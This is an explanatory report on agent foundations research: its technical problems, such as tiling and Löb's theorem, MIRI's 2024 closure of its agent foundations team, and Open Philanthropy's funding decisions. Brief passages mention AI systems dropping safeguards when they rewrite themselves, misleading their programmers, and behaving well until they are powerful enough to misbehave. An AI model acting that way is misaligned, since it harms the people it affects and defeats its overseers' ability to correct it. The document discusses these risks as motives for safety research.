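# Funding, Talent and Institutions for Agent Foundations Research After 2020

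## What agent foundations research is and how it is paid for

Agent foundations is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. Its researchers study agents in general, meaning systems that form beliefs about the world and act to bring about some outcomes rather than others. They ask how such a system should reason and when anyone could justifiably trust it. They use mathematical logic, probability, decision theory and a good deal of philosophy, and rarely work with trained AI models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, began the programme in 2013 and was the field's main employer until 2024, when it closed its agent foundations team.

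*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the field's open problems, starts from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, whereas standard theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from its environment. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world, so the model must leave things out. The agent also has to reason about itself as a physical object, made of parts that someone could alter and that can work against each other. The introductory page on agent foundations at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), adds the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how to reason without having worked out everything that follows from one's own beliefs. For example, a person who knows the rules of arithmetic may not know whether a given 200-digit number is prime. Textbook probability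 theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it gives every logical truth a probability of one.

### The tiling problem

An AI system that can rewrite its own code or build a successor might not keep a safeguard that its designers gave it against harming people. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles", like a repeating pattern on a floor, if an agent that has them has no motive to change them over time. They make this exact with a definition of trust. An earlier stage of an agent trusts a later stage if it would not prefer to modify the later stage when given the chance. The definition always refers to a stated set of possible modifications. A safeguard cannot tile alone, because the argument that it will persist relies on other properties, which must persist as well.

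Small risks accumulate when a system rewrites itself repeatedly. For example, a system with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each rewrite would have about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a thousand rewrites. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) therefore uses mathematical proof, which adds no new risk at each step as long as its axioms are true. The paper describes an agent that acts only after proving that the action serves its goal.

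If that agent considers building a successor that reasons by the same rules, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true before it can approve it. Since the two share their rules, the agent must in effect prove that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to this. Under the theorem, if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. The agent can still approve a successor with weaker rules, but that successor can only approve a weaker one again, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by proof, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any realistic agent must.

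Demski and colleagues studied the probabilistic case, where Löb's theorem does not apply, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), so the updateless agent pays. Since it already does what it would have committed to, it should have no need to rewrite itself to keep its commitments.

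In the proof, π is a policy, meaning a full plan of what to do in each situation, and eff(π) is the policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification. The proof assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Then E(u | π) = E(u | eff(π)) for every π, so no policy that includes self-modification can beat all the policies that leave the agent as it is.

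Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation picks the whole plan, so no stage of the agent ever has to trust another. They are more interested in whether an agent can trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict. A version of the theory that chooses one action at a time comes closer to that case, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose such an agent is offered $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice and nothing for a mixture, and its memory of the first press is erased. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, and would do better to rewrite itself. To prove a tiling result for this version, Demski and colleagues had to assume that such coordination failures do not happen, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They present their theorems as sketches that are far from practical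 advice. In a follow-up paper, self-modification is no longer a separate class of action whose effects are certain, and every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust project update*, describes that paper as an incremental improvement.

The question is also studied outside the field. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a paper on AI systems that modify themselves, lists tiling agents among its forerunners, along with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

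### A narrow and a broad sense

The name "agent foundations" has two senses. In the narrow sense it means the research programme that MIRI began in 2013, which covers logical uncertainty, decision theory, an agent's trust in itself and its successors, and the problems of embedded agency that grew out of these. MIRI introduced the label partly to distinguish this programme from the machine learning programme it published in 2016. In the broad sense the name covers any research that seeks a basic theory of agency, whoever does it. The *Agent Foundations* index on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, uses the broad sense and includes posts on new theories of imprecise probability, idealised learning machines, and how different minds might arrive at the same concepts.

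Mathematical alignment is a still wider category, which adds learning theory, causal models and the mathematical study of trained neural networks. Counts of people and money depend on which definition is used. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the whole of AI safety, estimates that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents study how structure develops inside neural networks during training, and another 10 to 50 study the geometry of what networks represent. Including both lines of work could add as many as 100 full-time equivalents, perhaps more than the entire narrow field. It would also add funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, which the survey lists among those paying for the work on geometry. The definition also affects claims of decline, because the narrow field lost its central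 institution in 2024, while groups and conferences in the broad field have multiplied since.

### Why the work fits poorly into ordinary funding

Altair calls the field "both pre-paradigmatic and interdisciplinary" in *About this wiki*, which introduces the agenda of his small research group, Dovetail. In a later essay, *Agent foundations* (2025), he says that it is not really mathematics and not really science. He wants to understand powerful agents as things in the world, but he works by reading mathematics books, thinking and trying to prove theorems. A mathematics panel might well find the theorems slight, and a science panel will ask which experiments he plans. He has none, because the agents he studies do not exist yet and he would not want anyone to build one as a test.

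The research also needs very little computing power, which makes it cheap. But companies and governments often support safety researchers by giving them access to computing power, which doesn't cover a theorist's living expenses. Nearly the whole cost is one person's time, so a funder has to be willing to pay a salary to someone who may produce no results for a year or two.

Results are hard to evaluate because a theorem can be correct but useless. Yudkowsky defended the tiling work with an analogy to chess. He argued that a recipe for perfect play with unlimited computing power is very far from a working chess program, but someone who cannot give even that recipe is confused about the game. A commenter replied in 2013 that so many models of future AI were possible that work on any single one would almost certainly prove irrelevant. In 2025, a reader of Altair's essay, a self-described outsider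 to AI safety, asked why anyone should fund mathematics that is never tested. The reader argued that people and present-day AI models are both at least partly agents, so a theory that does not cover them probably will not cover later systems either. Others answered that Turing machines and information theory also came from thought rather than experiment. The critic has good grounds for saying that existing agents could expose a bad theory, and Altair gives little reason to ignore them. Testing theories against existing agents would help a funder reject failures, but it would not show, two years into a grant, whether a promising formalism is making progress.

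Much of the work appears on forums rather than in journals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released their 2013 paper as an unreviewed draft and asked for comments on LessWrong. MIRI did not publish some of its later work at all. Demski, who worked there for years, writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secrecy slowed the research by cutting it off from feedback, and that he was never clear what would happen if the team found something good. Universities and public research councils judge researchers by their publication records, so they have little basis for assessing someone in that position. One exception is Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning theory for alignment and published two papers in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

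### How researchers are paid

Money reaches these researchers by several routes, which differ greatly in how long they last. The lengths below are typical, not fixed.

| Form | How it works | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Salary at a non-profit | The organisation employs the researcher and sets the direction | Open-ended, until the organisation changes course or runs short |
| General support | A funder gives to an organisation, which spends the money as it sees fit | One or two years at a time |
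| Individual grant | A funder pays one person for a proposed piece of work | Six months to two years |
| Regranting | A funder gives a well-informed person a budget to award as grants | Often a year or less |
| Fiscal sponsorship | An established charity receives and administers money for a group with no legal status of its own | As long as the agreement runs; it brings in no money by itself |
| Fellowship stipend | A programme pays a newcomer to work with a mentor | A few months, sometimes with an extension |
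| University or company post | The employer pays, usually in return for teaching or for work on its own priorities | One to six years for junior university posts; open-ended for permanent ones |
| Small donors | Many people pay monthly through a site such as Patreon | Month to month |

Demski's career since 2024 has involved half of these. After MIRI closed his team, he spent much of his research time applying for grants and jobs. By August he had secured nothing and opened a Patreon page. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then on offer, $50 a month, to earn a salary; 200 would bring in $120,000 a year. Others urged him to add much higher tiers, and someone soon signed up at $500. Grants and donations have since paid for his research in 2025 and 2026. In January 2026 he was already asking for money for 2027 on Manifund, a website where donors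 pay for individual projects. His money will last long enough that he is better placed than most, but he still has to start raising money for each year well before it begins.

Manifund also hosts regranting. When Apart Research, an AI safety group outside agent foundations, sought funding in 2025, four regrantors gave $115,000 of the $135,000 it raised on the site. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave $100,000 of that, with a one-sentence explanation. Regrantors can decide quickly and without a committee, which suits research that few people can assess, but the decision depends entirely on the regrantor's judgment.

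Larger grants come with more conditions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, open to applications until August 2026, offers grants of up to $300,000, or of $300,000 to $1 million, for one to two years. It funds research on how groups of AI systems behave, which partly overlaps with the theory of agency. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names a receiving charity and a purpose for each grant to be paid by the fund's backer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, so groups without charitable status can take part through a fiscal sponsor. The newest option, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), pays evaluators 2 per cent of the amount they recommend to donors. It accepts applications from charities, companies and individuals, expects to place about $20 million in its first round and hopes to run another every three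 months.

### Events from 2013 to 2026

- 2013: MIRI turns from research on strategy to technical research. In June it releases the draft paper on tiling agents.
- 2017: MIRI moves its main effort to new, engineering-heavy research, and agent foundations continues beside it.
- November 2018: the full text of *Embedded Agency* appears on LessWrong.
- December 2020: MIRI announces that the research push of 2017 has largely failed, and begins to scale back.
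- 2023: MIRI puts policy and public communication ahead of research. In April a new agent foundations organisation, Orthogonal, announces itself. In October Kosoy advertises an agent foundations track in MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety.
- Mid-2024: MIRI closes its agent foundations team. In the same year researchers hold the first ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment, and Altair invites applicants to a fellowship at Dovetail.
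- 2025: Carnegie Mellon University hosts an agent foundations conference. In April the organisers of ILIAD publish its proceedings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends a grant to the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE).
- 2026: a second agent foundations conference follows at Carnegie Mellon. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, names its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications; UK AISI puts the money available at £27 million. In July AIXI Labs, named after a mathematical model of an ideal agent, announces its start.

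## Why MIRI's leaders stopped the work

MIRI's leaders stopped supporting agent foundations because they no longer expected technical alignment research of any kind to succeed in time. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous October, explained why in a January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024). He argued that AI systems smarter than people may be only a few years away, and that building them soon would very likely cause human extinction because nobody knows how to make such a system pursue what people intend. He thought the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what the problem requires, and that most researchers were working on side problems or assuming the main difficulty away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the general abilities of a person) was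 nine years.

Bourgon concluded that governments would have to step in. MIRI's first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until scientists understand it far better. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project if they later decide to. MIRI had long thought such an agreement so hard to reach that a technical solution was more promising, but by 2023 its leaders thought the agreement was more promising. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and they now thought researchers had less time. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. An article in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic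 signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Bourgon wrote that MIRI's new plan, which focused on policy efforts, seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. His argument requires only that MIRI's people and money could do more elsewhere, not that agent foundations is bad research.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI before Bourgon and then became its president, hold the more radical view that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment at all. They would prefer research into enhancing human intelligence, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, so that more capable people could take up the problem later. Others at MIRI were more hopeful, but the agent foundations team was there because of Yudkowsky and Soares.

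### The verdict of December 2020

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus only from 2013 to 2017. MIRI then put most of its effort into a new programme that involved much more engineering, which its leaders judged a failure in December 2020. Soares explained the decision in that year's update (MIRI, 2020). The programme had looked for practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without building on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train nearly all current AI models. MIRI kept most of the work private. At the end of 2019 it saw steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

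A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the researchers had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The leaders stopped partly because progress was too slow. Soares described alignment as a field working to a deadline, where it is better to drop a slow line of research for one that might succeed in time. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the programme and others began new experiments. The leaders did not adopt other groups' methods because they were just as pessimistic about most alignment proposals from outside MIRI.

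The verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI listed separately among programmes that had run alongside the main one. MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption that an agent and its environment are separate things joined by a fixed channel of inputs and outputs. They treat the boundary as one of several ways to divide up a situation, which makes it easier to describe agents that contain smaller agents. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. Both bear directly on the problem of how an agent can model a world larger than itself.

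Soares complained that the 2017 programme was too slow for the time available, and he and Yudkowsky later made the same complaint about agent foundations.

### From smaller support to separation

During 2021 and 2022 MIRI searched for better plans, debated with other researchers and wrote up its reasons for alarm. It continued both research programmes on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team kept its size, but MIRI did not try to expand it. According to a staff member, MIRI's policy in this period was to make sure that any alignment idea with even a slight chance of working received funding, whether or not the researchers were at MIRI, but to make an idea its main focus only if the chance looked substantial. Its leaders knew of no idea that met the second standard.

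Soares handed over to Bourgon in October 2023. In MIRI's announcement, he wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. MIRI's January 2024 update named policy, communications and research as its objectives, with research probably third. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the leaders wrote that they were still supporting several technical research programmes, but they were already discussing the agent foundations team's future with its members. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski writes that the process took up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

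The team left at the end of June. MIRI explained in a newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but that rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly doubtful that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, as they had done with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Donors could then have given money for the team's use alone. The leaders praised the team's work and wrote that parting ways made the most sense, but did not explain why they rejected either option.

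In the discussion that followed, a staff member explained more fully that MIRI's leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though the staff member personally thought the world was better off because the work existed. This standard is stricter than the earlier policy of helping any idea with a slight chance. It also does not fully explain why MIRI refused to provide fiscal sponsorship, which would have required administration and the use of its name but not salaries.

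### MIRI's finances

A shortage of money did not force the decision. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two gifts of cryptocurrency. An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, of which it could spend up to $2.5 million in each year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave about $4.4 million. The two gifts made up most of MIRI's unusually high income in 2021. The figures below are from its US tax filings, available in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

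| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 |

MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025. Towards the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years and more than it had usually held when it asked donors for money. Its filing for 2024 shows somewhat higher spending and lower net assets than projected, but the $15.2 million in net assets would still have covered more than two years of spending at the 2024 rate.

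The team also cost little relative to these sums. Garrabrant received about $207,000 in pay and other compensation in 2023. Five researchers at that rate would have cost about $1 million a year, roughly a twentieth of what MIRI held at the start of 2024.

Money still played a lesser part in the decision. Donations fell from $1.6 million in 2022 to $0.6 million in 2024, and MIRI was spending its savings while it hired for new teams in communications and technical governance (research on how governments could monitor and limit AI development). It did not know whether the funders who had paid for its alignment research would pay for campaigning. Paying theorists therefore used up reserves that the leaders wanted for other work. But donations were low partly because MIRI had not been asking for them, and it turned down the one option in which others would have paid the team.

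### Objections from inside and outside MIRI

One reader of the June newsletter thought that the decision undercut MIRI's own campaign for a pause in AI development. The reader argued that a pause is useful because of what people do with the extra time, and asked why an organisation calling for one would refuse even to act as fiscal sponsor for the research. If the plan was to wait for a generation of enhanced people, the reader added, those people would want as much earlier work as possible to start from. Another commenter expressed the aim as the length of a delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insight into alignment, so a delay with no research would be worth nothing.

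The staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, expected to sponsor more, and was open to projects that would be useful only if a pause happened. This addresses the charge that MIRI had given up on research, but does not explain why this team fell short. The objection is more serious if the pause is short. MIRI wants a pause with no fixed end, and over several decades new people could learn the subject and carry it further. They could not do so in two or three years, and a group that had already broken up would lose some of that time reassembling. A commenter who had drafted an open letter against the closure worried about a similar case, a short period in which AI systems could speed up research if the theorists were ready to use them.

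Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired as research manager in 2023, disagreed in a footnote to the January strategy. She accepted a short-term push on policy and communications, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She also expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from major regulation within one to three years. Her alternative would also have changed the agent foundations team's work. She wanted more experimental researchers and more technical work in support of safety standards, including theoretical frameworks that drew on MIRI's agent foundations experience. The leaders did not say whether the new focus they considered for the team resembled hers.

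A commenter on the January update challenged the leaders' premise most directly. The commenter thought that researchers could solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years, which is about as long as the median MIRI researcher expected to have. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast theory can progress. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and many of them started from similar assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that they thought carried light. Progress seemed impossible because they all shared the same wrong concepts, until Einstein showed that they did not need the ether.

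The commenter is right that a small, like-minded group's failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that the problem is beyond human reach. The example from physics is less persuasive, because people remember long searches that ended in a breakthrough better than those that ended in nothing. MIRI's leaders would also need more than the possibility of a breakthrough, because they were deciding where to put a limited staff. A MIRI staff member acknowledged in the same discussion that government intervention would look much less attractive without the premise that alignment will not be solved in time.

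During MIRI's fundraiser in late 2025, a different employee, speaking personally, told donors that the agent foundations team had been a clear success, producing a great deal of good research and ideas that had become basic to wider discussions of agency. The same person thought that MIRI's large research push on a speculative idea had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The praise for the agent foundations team counts against reading its closure as a finding that the research was poor, but it is compatible with the decision. Soares and Yudkowsky judged the work by whether it would help to align a superhuman system in time, and good papers that shape a field may still fail that test.

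Some readers saw an advantage in the separation. The commenter with the unpublished open letter had at first thought it a bad mistake, but changed their mind after talking to the team. An independent group could raise money, control its budget and set its agenda, instead of working for an organisation that had little hope for its research. Another reader expected MIRI to be freer to take controversial positions, and the researchers to find it easier to get money from funders who disliked MIRI's politics. But the new organisation did not yet exist. The team had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda when it left, so in the short run its members had no employer, though most of them later found other ways to continue.

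### What MIRI still pays for

MIRI never stopped technical alignment research, but it became a much smaller part of the organization's work, according to Duleba (2026) in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*. Duleba ran MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half and left early in 2026 to study alignment theory herself. She gave the same reason for keeping some of this research that critics had given in 2024: nobody at MIRI wants to halt AI research forever, so people will eventually need a technical solution.

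MIRI told donors in late 2025 that it continued to support a small amount of in-house alignment research. Its central budget projection for 2026 was about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research. The research figure also covers most of its governance work, so the amount for alignment must be well below $2.3 million, but MIRI did not give a separate figure.

MIRI's programme for newcomers has also moved towards governance. For early 2026 it advertised an eight-week research fellowship, run by its technical governance team, with a stipend of $1,200 a week. Fellows choose projects from the team's list or design their own within its agenda. Other activities MIRI has announced in 2026 include memos on international AI governance, a workshop on technical governance at a machine learning conference in Seoul, and AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

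## Why a large funder doubted the work, and what it paid for

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, doubted the value of agent foundations years before MIRI's leaders gave up on it. It still became MIRI's largest funder and covered about 60 per cent of the institute's budget in 2020 and 2021. Its staff published their doubts in 2016 and restated several of them in a 2025 call for research proposals.

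### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to judge, because it did not always belong to an academic subfield and few people had the background to assess it. Before deciding on a grant, the funder asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent three finished papers, a draft, and a result it had not yet written up. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, and the other was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. At the funder's request, MIRI gave preference to work by newer staff, because a large grant would mostly pay for hiring more of them.

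Four AI researchers served as technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, and Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each paper. The funder also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI asked to keep the unwritten result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey spent about 100 further hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

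Most of the reviewers thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in theorem provers (programs that construct and check proofs), which the outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. An unfinished draft by Kosoy received very mixed reviews. The advisers judged the output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and they thought a supervised student would do substantially better. This comparison covered only five results, so it understates MIRI's total output. According to Soares, then MIRI's director, MIRI released ten papers related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

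MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but decided on $500,000 for one year. Its staff thought they could have defended any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million. They gave something partly because they did not fully trust their own assessment. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy's staff credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention to it, and they wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. A small part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

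They also complained that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no practical experience of machine learning, and they believed its undiplomatic style had put some mainstream researchers off the alignment problem altogether.

The advisers agreed most strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Open Philanthropy did not explain this view in detail at the time, but Dewey gave a fuller account of his own reasoning in 2017.

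### Dewey's estimate

Dewey wrote about what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of its agenda that all five results belonged to. He first reconstructed MIRI's case, which he had found hard to pin down in many conversations. In his reconstruction, advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to correct a system once it is capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and make decisions, its designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so researchers should develop the account first. Dewey accepted that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's theory would describe the systems people built.

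One reason was that he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to explain, predict or fix a problem in a working AI system. The nearest examples were AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simpler ones. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much smaller benefit than MIRI was claiming. He also argued that an ideal theory ignores how much computation it would need, so engineers would have to approximate it and might lose the properties that made it attractive. Finally, the theory's concepts might not fit real systems. Someone could perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its inputs as a rough version of Solomonoff induction without learning anything about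 how the network works or when it will fail.

Dewey put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned systems at about 20 per cent if little other alignment research took place, and at about 10 per cent after allowing for other research. He instead favoured training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied on Christiano's argument that such training need not capture human values exactly, because a system with only a rough understanding of people would know that they do not want it to kill them, and could correct its other errors by asking them what they want. Dewey also expected earlier, weaker systems to reveal some of the problems caused by a lack of theory in time for researchers to respond. He admitted that researchers would get no such warning from a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough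 to misbehave.

Much of his remaining confidence in the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the machine learning of 2017. The 20-year condition matters because a longer wait would leave time for some other kind of AI to replace deep learning. Nearly a decade later, the leading systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the condition looks much more likely to hold than it did in 2016. The reviewers' conclusion could still be wrong, because a theory of ideal agents might help explain what trained networks become as they grow more capable, and they gave an opinion on that question without testing it.

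Even at 10 per cent, Dewey did not want the research to stop. Few other funders or AI researchers were likely to support it, so Open Philanthropy's money would make more difference there than in popular areas, and MIRI could use more money immediately. But he expected most of the value of early safety grants to come from drawing in machine learning researchers, and this work attracted few of them. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether the theory would apply, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

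### MIRI's replies

Soares called Dewey's reconstruction decent but wanted to change the third step. The danger, he wrote, is that small early design choices can make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later. He did not think software had to be free of bugs to be safe, and he expected most serious flaws simply to stop a system from working.

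Soares also rejected Dewey's test of usefulness, which was to ask which specific failures the research would prevent. He answered that MIRI had several predictable failures in mind, including systems that mislead their programmers, but that individual theorems did not correspond to individual failures. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will face it, and it hoped the results would be useful as probability theory is in machine learning. Soares later regretted trying to answer Dewey's question on its own terms, because this had encouraged the wrong idea of what the research was for.

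This is a coherent account of basic research, but it makes a funder's job harder. If the benefit is a better general understanding, a funder cannot check it by asking which danger a paper removes, and has to rely on experts' opinion of the research. But Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had predicted before the review that the reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares had told the funder he thought there was an 8 per cent chance that outside reviewers would call one of the papers good, and a 20 per cent chance for another.

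If MIRI was right that even good work would often get bad reviews, the bad reviews were weak evidence. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by good work of this kind 80 per cent of the time and by poor work 95 per cent of the time. A funder who initially thought the work equally likely to be good or poor should then lower its estimate that the work is good only from 50 to about 46 per cent. But a poor research programme could make the same prediction and would also turn out to be right, so the prediction can protect poor work from criticism.

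Soares blamed a misunderstanding for part of the outcome. MIRI had chosen the results it thought most important, not the ones most likely to impress a computer scientist. In one case, MIRI valued the finding that the methods in two of the papers were incompatible, which neither paper would show by itself. It had also submitted work on how ideal agents can reason about one another, but that work did not meet the funder's other criteria. Soares thought he had warned the funder that the papers gave little indication of MIRI's technical output, but the funder's staff thought he was dismissing only the outside reviews. Each side was surprised by the other's reaction.

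A critic in the public discussion found this unconvincing and could hardly imagine a fairer hearing. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had put in his 100 hours, and experts had read the papers. The critic argued that if MIRI could not persuade Dewey, it had little hope of persuading the wider field. Dewey thought communication explained only part of the problem, since the reviewers had generally described the papers' aims and conclusions accurately.

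His best argument against his own doubts came from decision theory. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work there was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers supported it. He put that down to social distance and poor communication, and recognised that AI researchers might be ignoring good work for the same reasons. He did not find this likely because a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory work seriously had given him their opinion of it, and he had nothing equivalent for the rest of the agenda.

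The review may have affected other donors. In its autumn 2016 fundraiser, MIRI told supporters that the $500,000 was not a full endorsement and mentioned that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. The same critic suspected that the review had made these donors cautious, while Soares worried that they might be leaving it to Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI. Neither had direct evidence. Soon afterwards, Dewey and his colleague Nick Beckstead named MIRI among ten reasonably strong options for individual donors.

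### Why the grants grew

Open Philanthropy had warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Instead it increased the support within about a year and then kept increasing it. Its general support for MIRI, listed in the table, totalled $14.6 million. It gave another $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work.

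| Award | Amount | Period | Who led the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Nick Beckstead, with Dewey and Holden Karnofsky |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Nick Beckstead |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including money added that November | Two years | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |

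In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the first increase. First, an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI had kept this result confidential in 2016, so the outside reviewers had not seen it. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had made more AI safety grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

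A single favourable review can reasonably count for more than several unfavourable ones if experts rarely like this sort of work. On the illustrative figures above, a good review would raise the estimate from 50 to 80 per cent. In practice the increase should be somewhat smaller, because the funder had consulted many people before finding an enthusiast. Its staff concluded that they now had a much firmer basis for thinking that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", although most of the advice they had received still left them sceptical.

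Open Philanthropy gave no new arguments for the later increases. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, the staff saw the advantages and drawbacks much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020. This explanation does not show whether the committee's members had become more hopeful about the theory, valued MIRI for other reasons, or had more money to distribute.

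The funder's annual support for MIRI grew about three and a half times between 2017 and 2020, and MIRI's own growth accounts for much of the rise. In 2017 the funder aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget. Its grant of $3.75 million over three years came to $1.25 million a year, which implies a budget of about $2.5 million. By 2019 MIRI was spending $6.1 million. In 2020 MIRI added the new grant to about $1.06 million still due from the previous one, for a total of about $8.76 million over two years. That came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of its expected budget. MIRI spent $14.5 million in those two years, close to its forecast.

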